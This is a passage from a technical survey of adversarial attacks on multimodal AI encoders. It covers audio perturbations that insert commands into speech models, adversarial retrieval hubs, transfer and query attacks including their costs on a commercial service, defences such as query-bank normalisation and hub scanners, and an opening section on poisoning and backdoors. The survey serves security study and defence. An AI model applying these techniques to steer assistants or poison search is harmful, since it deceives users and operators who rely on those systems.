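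With a budget of 0.02, the model's transcription of new recordings exactly matched "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time and "I will delete your data" 91.5% of the time. The rate for "Hey Qwen" was 72.8%, counting alternative spellings. Random noise of the same size never produced any of the phrases.

The attack copies real speech, so the language model receives vectors like those it normally processes, which probably helps explain the high success rate. But Ziv and colleagues tested only three phrases on one model. They measured what the model transcribed and did not test whether an assistant would carry out the command.

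Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, controlled models that also take video by adding an audible synthetic voice to the soundtrack. The voice stated a wrong answer, such as "The answer is" followed by one of the options. This provides a baseline for how much control an attacker can get without optimisation, but it doesn't realign an embedding, since the words are actually in the recording.

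The table gives the reported accuracy and the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice, both in per cent, before and after the attack. Having both figures lets readers distinguish disruption from control. WorldSense and MMA-Bench are sets of questions about videos.

| Model and test | Correct answers | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, WorldSense | 56 → 25 | 14 → 61 |
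| Gemini 3.7 Flash, WorldSense | 69 → 37 | 10 → 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, WorldSense | 67 → 52 | 10 → 32 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, MMA-Bench questions about sound | 95 → 84 | 0 → 7 |
| PandaGPT, MMA-Bench questions about the picture | 29 → 19 | 0 → 1 |

On WorldSense, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 32 points of accuracy and gave the attacker's answer 34 points more often, so the effect was almost entirely control rather than disruption. On MMA-Bench, the attack disrupted PandaGPT but hardly controlled it, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to the model's poor understanding of speech, not to robustness.

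The wording probably matters too. The same models followed the voice much less often on MMA-Bench, where it only described an object, than on WorldSense, where it named an answer option.

Making the speech hard to notice removed most of the effect. At normal volume, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer to 61% of the WorldSense questions. When most people could no longer detect the speech, the rate was 25%, compared with 18% without an attack.

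## Making one item match thousands of search queries

An attacker with something to advertise may want it to appear in every search. An item that turns up in many unrelated searches is called a hub, and some hubs arise without any attack. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make a far stronger hub by altering a single image or recording. Several of the same researchers had also worked on the 2023 attack that matches one input to one target.

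### Natural hubs

In a space with many dimensions, a point near the centre of a cloud of points tends to be the nearest neighbour of many others. Let V be the average squared distance of the points from their centre. The average squared distance between two points is then 2V, so a typical point is closer to the centre than to another typical point.

With few dimensions this hardly matters, because distances vary a lot and most points have some neighbour closer than the centre. For a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in d dimensions, the squared distance between two points has a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its average, which is 45% of the average in 10 dimensions and 4.5% in 1,000. A neighbour is closer than the centre only if its squared distance is less than about half the average. Roughly one point in ten is that close in 10 dimensions, but practically none is in 1,000, where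 half the average is 11 standard deviations below the average.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this in simulations in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, where the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions but always was in 1,000. On real text embeddings, the centre of a whole collection was the nearest neighbour less often as the collection grew, because more texts competed with it. The centres of small clusters were still the nearest neighbours of more than 74% of the texts. They also found almost no stored texts near any of these centres, so the best position for a hub is usually empty.

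Natural hubs also occur in searches between modalities. *Balance Act* (2023) reports severe cases across several benchmarks, where a few items appear in a disproportionate share of the results. Natural hubs are still weak compared with those an attacker can make. In a test with 5,000 MSCOCO images and 25,000 captions as queries, an image ranks first for five captions on average. The strongest natural hub on ImageBind ranked first for 102 captions.

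### Why the average works

The attack by Zhang, Suya and colleagues averages the embeddings of a sample of queries, usually 100, then uses PGD to move the embedding of an image or recording towards that average. The image or recording can be anything the attacker wants people to see or hear. PTA uses the same method to aim an image at many wordings of one concept.

Call the query embeddings u₁ to uₙ, all of length 1, and their average c:

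c = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ

For any item with an embedding z of length 1, the average similarity to the queries is

(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · z = c · z

The average similarity to the queries is largest when z points in the same direction as c, and its value is then |c|. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*.

The length of c depends on how similar the queries are to one another. Squaring it gives n² products, of which n compare a query with itself and equal 1. If the others average ρ, then

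|c|² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With many queries, the last term vanishes and the average similarity to the centre is √ρ, as in the elephant caption example. Even queries that have little in common can therefore be fairly close to their centre.

On ImageBind, texts have an average similarity of 0.219 to each other, so an item at their centre should have an average similarity to them of √0.219, or about 0.47. Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured 0.454. Images have an average similarity of 0.311 to their own captions, so the central item would match the captions better, on average, than the correct images do.

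The altered image couldn't quite reach the centre within its budget. Its average similarity to the captions was 0.392. Dividing this by 0.454 gives a cosine of 0.86 between the image and the centre, or an angle of about 30 degrees. That was close enough for its similarity to the captions to exceed that of the true pairs by 0.08 on average.

The same formula shows why a small sample of queries is enough. A new query has an expected similarity of ρ to each query in the sample, and so its similarity to the sample's centre is about ρ/|c|. For ρ = 0.219, this gives:

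| Queries in the sample | Expected similarity of a new query to the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |

In the experiments, too, success levelled off at about 100 queries. Aiming the hub at the average of the queries put it first in 85.1% of searches, compared with only 11.8% when it was aimed at the single most central query. No query is close to the average, not even the most central one.

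### How often the hub ranks first

A high average doesn't guarantee first place, because the hub has to score higher than all 5,000 images for a given caption. On ImageBind it ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, about 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made 100 hubs for each model, starting each one from a random image with a budget of 16/255, and added them to the collection one at a time. The table gives the average results in per cent.

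| Model | Hub first | Hub in top ten | Right image first, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 99.0 | 48.4 → 10.9 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4 | 98.9 | 48.5 → 11.3 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 28.3 → 1.4 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 87.5 | 18.8 → 8.8 |

One hub mostly pushes the right image down by one place. On ImageBind, the right image was in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, compared with 81.0% without the hub. A user who looks past the first result will usually find the right image, although an attacker could add more than one hub.

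Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the hub's first-place rate on ImageBind to 62.8%. Raising it to 64/255 increased the rate to only 91.5%, so the attacker gains little from making the change more visible.

Altered recordings worked less well than altered images, but still far better than any natural hub. In a collection of 816 AudioCaps clips, with a budget of 0.05, the altered recording ranked first for 52.2% of captions on ImageBind and 58.0% on AudioCLIP, and in the top ten for 81.3% and 85.8%, respectively.

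### Why searching images with images is harder to attack

When the queries were also images, the hub ranked first in only 5.5% of searches on ImageBind and 4.1% on the OpenCLIP transformer. This test used bird photographs, and the collection contained one photograph of each of 200 species.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues suspect that the modality gap explains the difference. A caption has an average similarity of 0.014 to a random image and 0.311 to the right one, so an altered image that leaves the image region and reaches 0.392 has little competition. Images have an average similarity of 0.292 to one another. By the formula above, an item at their centre would score about √0.292, or 0.54. This is much higher than a random image would score, but not necessarily higher than a picture of the same thing. In the CrossFire paper's tiger example, a real and a generated tiger had a similarity of 0.67.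 Bird photographs are probably more alike than random images, which would raise all these figures, but the right bird would still score higher than the central item.

The hub's other ranks fit this explanation. It was in the top ten for 87.7% of searches on ImageBind, so it ranked above most of the wrong birds and below the right one and a few lookalikes. However, the collection has only 200 photographs, so the top ten is 5% of it.

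### One text that matches many images

An attacker can also create a text that ranks high for many images. PGD can't adjust a text, so Deguchi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 5,000 images and trained a network to turn embeddings back into text. They then improved the result by replacing one token at a time. The finished text was a string of unrelated words and symbols.

For 78.6% of MSCOCO test images, a small CLIP model scored this string as more similar to the image than a human-written caption. The string had less effect in search, where it had to outscore every caption in the collection instead of just one. Adding it once lowered the share of images whose top-ranked caption was correct from 50.5% to 44.2%. A much more accurate CLIP model from Apple fell further, from 70.4% to 41.1%, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model safer. SigLIP 2, a Google model trained with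 a different loss, fell from 69.4% to 54.2%.

As the search for the string progressed, its embedding moved from the text region towards the centre of the image embeddings. Unlike an altered photograph, the string is easy for people to spot because it is nonsense.

### Hubs for a single subject

A general hub is easy to notice because it appears in so many searches. An attacker may prefer a hub that appears only in searches about a chosen subject, and can make one by averaging only queries on that subject. Zhang, Suya and colleagues defined subjects in two ways. For word-based hubs, they took all captions containing a given word, such as "cars". For cluster-based hubs, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning. The table shows the percentage of searches in which each hub ranked first or in the top ten on ImageBind.

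| Hub | Intended queries: first / top ten | Unrelated queries: first / top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6 / 61.7 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| Cluster-based | 100.0 / 100.0 | 8.6 / 18.4 |

Cluster-based hubs are less selective than they may appear. A cluster contains about 25 captions, but its hub also matches 8.6% of all the others, which is more than 2,100. The hub therefore matches over 80 times as many unrelated captions as intended ones, and about 20 times as many captions as the strongest natural hub. Zhang, Suya and colleagues call this a modest trade-off, but a site that monitors how often each image appears in results would probably notice such a hub.

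The word-based hub did worse than expected. Captions that share a word should be at least as close to their own centre as to the centre of all captions, yet the word-based hub ranked first for only 28.6% of them, while a general hub ranked first for 85.1% of all captions. According to the paper, the attack works better when the queries share a broader meaning. That explains why the cluster-based hubs led, but not why a general hub did so well when its queries share even less.

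### When the attacker doesn't know the queries

The 100 sample queries in the main tests came from the same set of captions as the test queries. An attacker without access to a site's searches would have to take sample queries from elsewhere. Zhang, Suya and colleagues built hubs from the texts of three other datasets and tested them on MSCOCO captions. The table shows the first-place rates in per cent.

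| Source of the sample queries | General hub | Word-based hub | Cluster-based hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8 | 18.2 | 71.6 |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6 | 58.9 | 96.7 |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 35.8 | 67.1 | 91.1 |

The general hub depends heavily on a good guess. Video captions gave less than half the original rate of 85.1%, even though they describe much the same people, objects and scenes as MSCOCO captions.

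The cluster-based figures look better partly because each hub was tested only on captions from its own cluster. The clusters came from a mixture of the outside texts and the MSCOCO captions, so those captions were already close to the hub's sample queries. The result suggests that an attacker can match queries about a subject using someone else's descriptions of it, as long as users describe it similarly.

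### Attacks without the model's weights

Zhang, Suya and colleagues also tried two black-box methods. In the transfer test, they computed each hub on three of their four models together and used it against the fourth. In the query-only test, they used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the target model's output embeddings, and allowed it 100,000 requests per hub. By chance, an image would rank first for 0.02% of captions.

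| Target | With weights: first (%) | Transfer: first (%) | Query-only: first (%) | Query-only: top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 | 15.2 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4 | 76.2 | 0.7 | 15.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 23.4 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 22.9 |

The two high transfer rates are weak evidence that hubs carry over to unknown models. ImageBind's image and text encoders came from OpenCLIP, and each model was one of the surrogates used to attack the other. Their accuracy without an attack was also almost identical, so the attacker in these tests nearly had the target's weights. Transfer between unrelated designs almost completely failed. Subject hubs followed the same pattern. When transferred from ImageBind to OpenCLIP, cluster-based hubs had a first-place rate of 100% and word-based hubs had a rate of 26.1%. Transfer between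 other pairs was much weaker.

This may not protect many real systems, since developers tend to choose from a few popular encoders and an attacker can often guess which. The query-only attack doesn't require knowing the encoder and had some effect on every model, but it rarely ranked the item first.

The test closest to a real product used an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database. The application runs on a version of CLIP whose weights the researchers didn't have, so they computed the hubs on OpenCLIP. On the same bird photographs, the hub ranked first in 7.5% of searches and in the top five in 31.7%. The same kind of hub had reached the top five in 61.0% of searches on OpenCLIP, where the researchers had the weights. The right species ranked first about as often as before, in 24.5% of searches compared with 25.4%.

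### Query-bank normalisation

Search engineers had been trying to suppress natural hubs long before anyone made them on purpose. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) presents a well-known method that lowers the scores of items that match too many queries, without retraining the model.

The system keeps a bank of typical queries and lists every item that ranks first for at least one of them. When a user's query arrives and the top result is on that list, the system replaces each item's similarity s with

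exp(βs) / Σₖ exp(βpₖ)

Here p₁ to p_K are the item's similarities to the K bank queries that match it best, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the top result isn't on the list, the ordinary ranking stands.

Suppose that β is 20 and K is 10. A general hub with a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to all ten bank queries gets a score of 0.10. The right image has a similarity of only 0.31 to the user's query. If its similarity is also 0.31 to one bank query and 0.05 to the other nine, it gets a score of 0.95 and ranks above the hub.

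In tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, this worked very well against general hubs on ImageBind but poorly against hubs aimed at a particular subject. The table shows first-place rates in per cent.

| | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| General hub | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Word-based hub, intended queries | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Cluster-based hub, intended queries | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Cluster-based hub, unrelated queries | 8.6 | 0.1 |
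| Right image, with a general hub present | 10.9 | 49.7 |

The defence even improved search slightly when there was no attack, raising the share of captions for which the right image ranked first from 48.4% to 49.9%.

A subject hub survives because the bank contains few queries like the ones it targets. If the hub ranks first for no bank query, it never gets onto the list. The second-to-last row shows that normalisation can also help hide a cluster-based hub, because it removes nearly all the unrelated appearances that might have exposed the hub but barely reduces the intended ones.

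A bigger bank would cover more subjects, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues estimate that a large service might need millions or billions of queries. The system also has to update the list and the stored similarities whenever someone adds an item. If it updates them only periodically, a new hub can work until the next update. With a variant that runs more than 100 times faster, the general hub again ranked first for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%, compared with 12.2% for the full method.

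Processing images before embedding them was less attractive because steps such as JPEG compression and blurring made ordinary search worse, and a hub computed to account for these steps still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

### Looking for hubs in the collection

A site can also search for hubs and remove them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open scanner, developed largely at Cisco, that runs thousands of sample queries and flags items that come up unusually often. They planted ten general hubs among about 5,000 MSCOCO images. The scanner ranked nine of them among the ten most suspicious items and all ten among the top 20. But they had optimised the hubs' embeddings directly, with no underlying image and no limit on the changes, which may have made the hubs easier to spot than altered photographs.

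Hubs aimed at a subject were again hard to detect. When 15 harmless general hubs were also present, none of the ten subject hubs ranked in the scan's top ten. They did stand out when the scan used only queries on their subject, so the scanner can find them if someone checks that subject.

For text collections, by contrast, Pathak and Sharma (2026) found in *When Global Gating Is Enough* that when they checked texts before admitting them, separate checks for each subject added nothing to a single overall check. They attribute this to text embeddings lying in a narrow cone, so that moving an item towards one subject's queries also moves it towards queries in general. The cluster-based image hubs also appeared for unrelated queries, which fits this explanation. However, the overall check also flagged 86% of natural hubs, so someone would still have to decide which flagged texts were harmless.

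All these methods depend on the right sample queries. Li and colleagues used stored texts as the sample and removed any text that came up too often. This cut the planted hubs' share of top-ten places in one collection from 77% to 7% when the hubs were placed at the centres of stored texts. Their share only fell from 93% to 92% when they were placed at the centres of typical user questions, whose embeddings differ somewhat from those of the stored texts.

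## Attacks without access to the target encoder

An attacker often can't download the encoder they want to fool. Commercial services keep their weights private, and a company may not disclose which encoder its product uses. There are three ways round this:

- In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one or more surrogates and uses it against the target unchanged.
- In a query attack, the attacker submits many slightly different versions of an input to the target and keeps the changes that help.
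- In a combined attack, the attacker starts the queries from an input that already fools a surrogate.

Transfer attacks are cheap and hard to notice because the target receives only the finished input, but the attacker can't tell in advance whether they will work. Query-based attacks give the attacker feedback, but the queries cost money, and a service could notice thousands of nearly identical requests.

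### Why a perturbation can work on another encoder

The simple scorer described earlier multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knew the weights could shift the score by 0.59 by changing every value one step. Another attacker might know only the weights of a similar scorer, which match the target's weights in sign for 60% of the values. If all the weights have the same size, 60% of the changes push the score the right way and 40% the wrong way. The shift is then 20% of 0.59, or 0.12, which could still reverse many rankings. If the signs match for only half the values, the changes cancel out and the attack does not transfer.

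Several surrogates together work better than one. Suppose that the best directions of change for any two encoders, including the target, have a cosine similarity of ρ. The average direction for K surrogates then has a similarity to the target's direction of

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The same formula gave the similarity of a new query to a hub built from K sample queries. If ρ is 0.2, the result is 0.20 for one surrogate, 0.40 for 16 and 0.43 for 64, and it cannot exceed 0.45. The first few surrogates therefore help most. Real encoders are nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide.

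### Transfer between related and unrelated encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer with 100 ImageNet pictures and random target labels, at a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the target encoder chose the attacker's label.

| Perturbation computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
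| OpenCLIP, transformer | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Attacks transferred almost completely between related encoders but hardly at all between transformers and ResNets. ImageBind starts from a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP from a ResNet-50 version. Zhang, Suya and colleagues later found that hubs transferred in much the same way.

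The last row shows that one altered picture can fool two very different encoders at once, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know which of several popular encoders a product uses. It doesn't show transfer to an unfamiliar architecture. The two OpenCLIP results are white-box, since the attack used those encoders' weights. ImageBind and AudioCLIP each had a close relative among the surrogates, and AudioCLIP's 90% is barely above the 88% achieved with its relative as the only surrogate.

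The AudioCLIP results are for a partly trained version that its makers released for compatibility with CLIP. Zhang and colleagues found that the altered pictures did not transfer to the version saved at the end of training.

### One pattern for many CLIP models

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on a much larger scale in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They used pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders to compute universal perturbations, each a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They then tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pools, at a perturbation budget of 12/255.

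For the untargeted attack, they measured what share of its accuracy each encoder lost. For the targeted attack, they added the attacker's text to the list of categories and counted how often that text ranked first. The table gives averages over the nine encoders.

| Surrogates in the pool | Accuracy lost, eight datasets (%) | Target first, eight datasets (%) | Target first, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
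| 1 | 48.4 | – | – |
| 16 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 50.1 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 57.2 |

The gains level off much as the formula above predicts. The targeted attack has the higher average, even though it is harder. One reason is that an untargeted pattern can push nearly every picture into one category, and pictures that belong there still count as correct. On CIFAR-10, for example, one encoder labelled 87.6% of the altered pictures as ships, so it presumably still labelled the real ships correctly.

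Success rates also varied widely around the average. The targeted attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs, but only 54.5% of the time on photographs of cars. The number of categories can't fully explain the variation, since CIFAR-100 and a dataset of food photographs have almost the same number but had success rates of 99.8% and 79.6%. CIFAR pictures are tiny, so they may contain too little detail to offset the effect of the added pattern.

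Search was much harder to manipulate than classification. When Huang and colleagues searched 3,900 MSCOCO images for the attacker's text, the altered image ranked 168th on average, even with the largest pool. An altered image can match the attacker's text better than it matches any other category name on a list, yet still match that text less closely than many real photographs do.

These results qualify the earlier finding that attacks don't transfer between architectures. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on ResNets did poorly against transformers, but those computed on transformers could also fool ResNets. Their perturbations also had to work on many images and many encoders, so they couldn't depend on the peculiarities of one model, whereas Zhang and colleagues fitted each perturbation to one picture and at most two encoders.

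None of the nine test encoders was in the pools, but the largest pool included close relatives of four of them, meaning encoders of a different size trained with the same method on the same dataset. The other five were OpenAI's original CLIP models, and no encoder in the pools was trained on OpenAI's dataset. The averages combine both groups, so they may overstate how well the attack would work on an encoder with no close relatives in the pool.

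The patterns also affected chat models that use CLIP-style image encoders. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", the chat model LLaVA described an image of a city at night as "A shark is flying over a city". The outputs were usually less close to the target text, with an average word-overlap score of at most 18 out of 100 on each of the four models tested.

### Queries and the Titan test

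An embedding service gives an attacker unusually detailed feedback because it returns the whole vector, whereas a classifier may return only a label. The attacker can embed the target text once and then calculate exactly how much closer each altered image's embedding is to the text's.

Working out a gradient from this feedback would be slow, because changing one colour value at a time would take 150,528 requests per step. Zhang and colleagues instead used random search, which changes many values at once and keeps any change that helps. They could also reward a picture for moving away from the wrong labels, if they knew what those labels were.

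This attack needed an average of 4,112 queries against AudioCLIP and succeeded every time. The attack on ImageBind described earlier took 18,942 queries. Both attacks stopped as soon as the target label ranked first.

The researchers also attacked Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding model, without knowing its design. The test was published in 2024, so it is now old, and it covered only 50 pictures.

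| Attack on Titan | Success (%) | Average similarity to the target | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 30 | 0.40 | 20,919 |
| Queries starting from a transferred picture | 42 | 0.42 | 18,019 |

Only 3% of the pictures fooled Titan by transfer alone, but starting from a transferred picture seemed to help, perhaps because it was already closer to the target. The improvement was six pictures out of 50, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the combined attack may work beyond related encoders, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

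The false matches on Titan were weaker than its true pairs, which had an average similarity of 0.47. In the white-box attack on ImageBind, by contrast, false matches were far closer than true ones. An attacker may therefore get a wrong label from a commercial service without getting a match strong enough to control an image generator or captioner.

At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per image, the reported average query counts come to $1.26 per picture for queries alone and $1.08 for the combined attack. Those averages probably exclude failed attempts, because the limit was 100,000 queries, and if the 70% of attempts that failed had all reached it, the average would have been at least 70,000. If each failure is counted at the full limit, a successful picture would cost about $15 with queries alone and about $9 with the combined attack. Google's Gemini Pro embedding service charged $0.0025 per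 image at the time, about 42 times Amazon's price.

Two later papers tested commercial embeddings, but neither shows how easily someone could realign an image on the services that Google and Amazon now sell. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests eight embedding models, some proprietary, with an attack that alters text rather than images or sounds. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) covers commercial models from Google and Cohere, but it measures how much an embedding reveals about its image.

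### Audio systems built on public CLAP models

Attackers may not need to know a product's exact encoder if they can guess where it came from. Torp and colleagues tested this for sound by building attacks on four public CLAP models, two from Microsoft and two from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets and models. They then used the attacks against other audio systems, which they had not queried while building the attacks.

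They compared three attacks, two of which make a small change to an existing recording. One moves the recording's embedding towards those of real sounds of the target kind. The other, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' Adversarial Illusions attack, moves it towards the embedding of the target text. Both had a perturbation budget of 0.0025, which put the added noise about 28 to 32 decibels below the recording.

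The third attack replaces the recording with a new sound of the same kind. To make a gunshot pass for hammering, it generates several gunshots and picks one that CLAP classifies as hammering. To check that the result still counts as a gunshot, Torp and colleagues used two audio models unrelated to CLAP and required at least one of them to be 90% confident. No people listened to the sounds, so it isn't known how many would still sound like gunshots to a person.

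The table shows the percentage of ESC-50 sounds for which each system chose the attacker's category. Audio Flamingo 1, Pengi and Audio Flamingo 2 are language models that accept sound.

| System | Audio encoder | Generated sounds | Changes towards sounds | Changes towards text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four public CLAP models, average | attacked directly | 85.8 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | public CLAP, unchanged | 45.4 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
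| Pengi | CLAP, fine-tuned | 31.8 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | separately trained CLAP | 8.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

All three attacks did about equally well on the models they were built on, and generated sounds did best on all other models. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises in ten categories, generated sounds fooled Audio Flamingo 2 31.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% and 7.1% for the other two attacks.

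Much of the drop in the second row must come from parts of the system outside the encoder, such as the way it prepares the sound or the layers that turn the encoder's output into an answer, rather than from transfer between encoders. Audio Flamingo 1 uses one of the four public encoders with its weights unchanged. Changes towards text fooled that encoder 89.5% of the time on its own, but almost never fooled the complete system. One possible explanation is the modality gap, since the later layers learned to handle embeddings of sounds, not embeddings that resemble those of texts.

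Captioning results don't fully support that explanation. When recordings were altered towards an attacker's text, EnCLAP, a captioner with an unchanged CLAP encoder, produced captions very close to that text. On AudioCaps, these captions scored 0.65 out of 1 against the attacker's text, the same as its captions for unaltered recordings scored against their true descriptions. Given a generated replacement for a recording of splashing water and speech, EnCLAP produced the caption "A gun is fired several times".

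### Crossing to a separately trained encoder

Audio Flamingo 2 uses AF-CLAP, a CLAP-type encoder that shares no weights with the four public models. Torp and colleagues tested AF-CLAP directly by adding an adversarial sound to a search collection and checking whether it ranked in the top ten for the attacker's chosen caption. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Public CLAP models, AudioCaps | AF-CLAP, AudioCaps | AF-CLAP, Clotho |
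|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sounds | 93.4–97.9 | 52.0 | 8.9 |
| Changes towards sounds | 65.3–86.6 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial Illusions | 91.7–99.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

The 52.0% is the best result for generated sounds on this encoder and is not typical. On Clotho the rate was 8.9%, and on AudioCaps the sound came first 10.8% of the time. Both collections have around a thousand clips, so a random clip would reach the top ten about 1% of the time. Altering existing recordings did no better than chance on Clotho.

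Torp and colleagues don't know why generated sounds transfer better. They suggest that an attack that generates sounds can choose among many valid ones, some of which may mislead several related encoders. An attack that makes small changes to a recording can only search close to that recording, where success may depend on details of the encoders the attack was built on. The generated sounds also have more freedom in this comparison because they have no perturbation budget. A larger budget for the altered recordings might narrow the difference in transfer, but it would make the noise more audible.

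Audio Flamingo 2 correctly classified 49.3% of real ESC-50 recordings but only 18.0% of generated sounds that weren't steered towards a target, so part of the disruption may come from the generator. The generator doesn't explain the attacker's control, though. On UrbanSound8K, unsteered sounds landed in the target category 5.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for steered ones.

Hussain and colleagues also report weak transfer of waveform changes, but their evidence is less clear. A sound that lowered VideoLLAMA2's chance of giving the right answer changed 10.3% of its correct answers, and 4.6% and 3.6% of those given by two Qwen models. The attack had so little success on VideoLLAMA2 that there was not much to transfer. Their attack on VideoLLAMA2's audio encoder lowered the similarity between original and altered outputs to 0.50. It also lowered the similarity to 0.62 on PANN, an encoder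 not used to build the attack. But noise louder than the recording would probably disturb any encoder, which is much easier than moving its output to a chosen meaning.

### When further training breaks an inherited attack

Developers often fine-tune a public encoder on their own data, and results differ on whether attacks on the public version still work afterwards. AudioCLIP's full training stopped attacks that had worked on a partly trained version. But when Torp and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION CLAP model on AudioCaps for 20 passes through the data, the success rate of generated sounds fell only from 86.4% to 82.1%. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds. Attacks that make small changes to a waveform also remained nearly as successful at the seven budgets tested, so the result doesn't depend on generating new sounds.

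A simple bound shows why both outcomes are possible. Let m be the target's lead in similarity over the next candidate, and suppose that fine-tuning changes each of the altered input's similarities by at most d. The target still ranks first as long as

m > 2d

If the target leads by 0.5, it stays first as long as no similarity changes by more than 0.25. An attack that stops as soon as the target ranks first leaves almost no lead, so slight retraining could undo it. The value of d may also be larger for altered inputs than for ordinary ones, because a perturbation relies on details of the weights that ordinary recognition may not need. Retraining could therefore defeat an attack without reducing the model's accuracy.

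The two kinds of training changed the model by very different amounts. AudioCLIP's final stage nearly halved its ImageNet accuracy, so it must have moved many image embeddings a long way. Torp and colleagues used a low learning rate, the usual contrastive loss, and clips from AudioSet, which the model had already been trained on. This mild adjustment probably left most of the old embedding space intact.

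Zhang and colleagues computed their attack on at most two encoders, neither of which was AudioCLIP itself, while Torp and colleagues used four, including the exact version they later fine-tuned. Torp and colleagues therefore knew more about the model, and their attack was less likely to depend on one encoder's peculiarities. Neither group varied the amount of retraining until the attack failed, so how much retraining it would take to stop either attack is unknown.

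Inherited attacks seem to survive light fine-tuning and fail when training substantially reorganises the embedding space. Pengi fits this pattern. Its developers fine-tuned the whole audio encoder, and all but one of the attacks on it did worse than on Audio Flamingo 1. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Developers therefore cannot depend on ordinary fine-tuning as a defence. The training most likely to stop old attacks is also the most likely to damage what the encoder already does well, and it does not protect against an attacker who obtains the new weights and computes a new perturbation.

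These tests don't show how well attacks transfer between the newer embedders that start from Qwen2.5-Omni. Their makers changed only a small share of its weights, which should help transfer. But Qwen2.5-Omni could hardly match sounds with captions before contrastive training, so each embedder may have learned a rather different space.

### Compression, playback and re-recording

A perturbation also has to survive any processing applied to the file before it reaches the encoder. Torp and colleagues compressed their sounds, removed high frequencies, added noise and lowered the sampling rate. Generated sounds withstood this processing better than waveform changes did. After resampling to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz, generated sounds still produced the attacker's category about 74% of the time on a public LAION model.

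The researchers then played the sounds through one speaker from a pair that cost about $250, and recorded them with an iPhone and a professional microphone outdoors on a busy Friday evening in Hollywood and inside a parked car. In the iPhone recordings, generated sounds led Audio Flamingo 2 to choose the attacker's category 18% to 19% of the time, compared with 1% to 12% for waveform changes. The original files of the generated sounds had succeeded 8.2% of the time on ESC-50 and 31.1% on UrbanSound8K.

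The microphone was always 46 centimetres directly in front of the loudspeaker. This setup is a fair model of someone holding a phone up to a loudspeaker, but not of a gunshot detector across a street, where echoes and distance would alter the sound much more.

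## Realignment through poisoned data and fine-tuning

An attacker can also change what the encoder learns, so that even an unaltered photograph gets the wrong embedding. The attacks described so far alter one file at a time and don't change the encoder.

*CorruptEncoder* (2022) distinguishes two ways to corrupt an encoder. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false examples in a dataset and waits for someone to train on it. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights of a clean encoder and passes it on. Getting an encoder from a trusted provider protects against model poisoning, but the provider may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

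Both methods can attach a wrong meaning to one item, such as a photograph. They can also plant a backdoor, which attaches the wrong meaning to any input that contains a trigger and leaves other inputs with normal embeddings.

### How a false pair moves an embedding

If an attacker adds a training example that pairs a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball, training pulls the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, as it would for a true pair. The strength of the pull is (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability the model gives to the caption and τ is the temperature.

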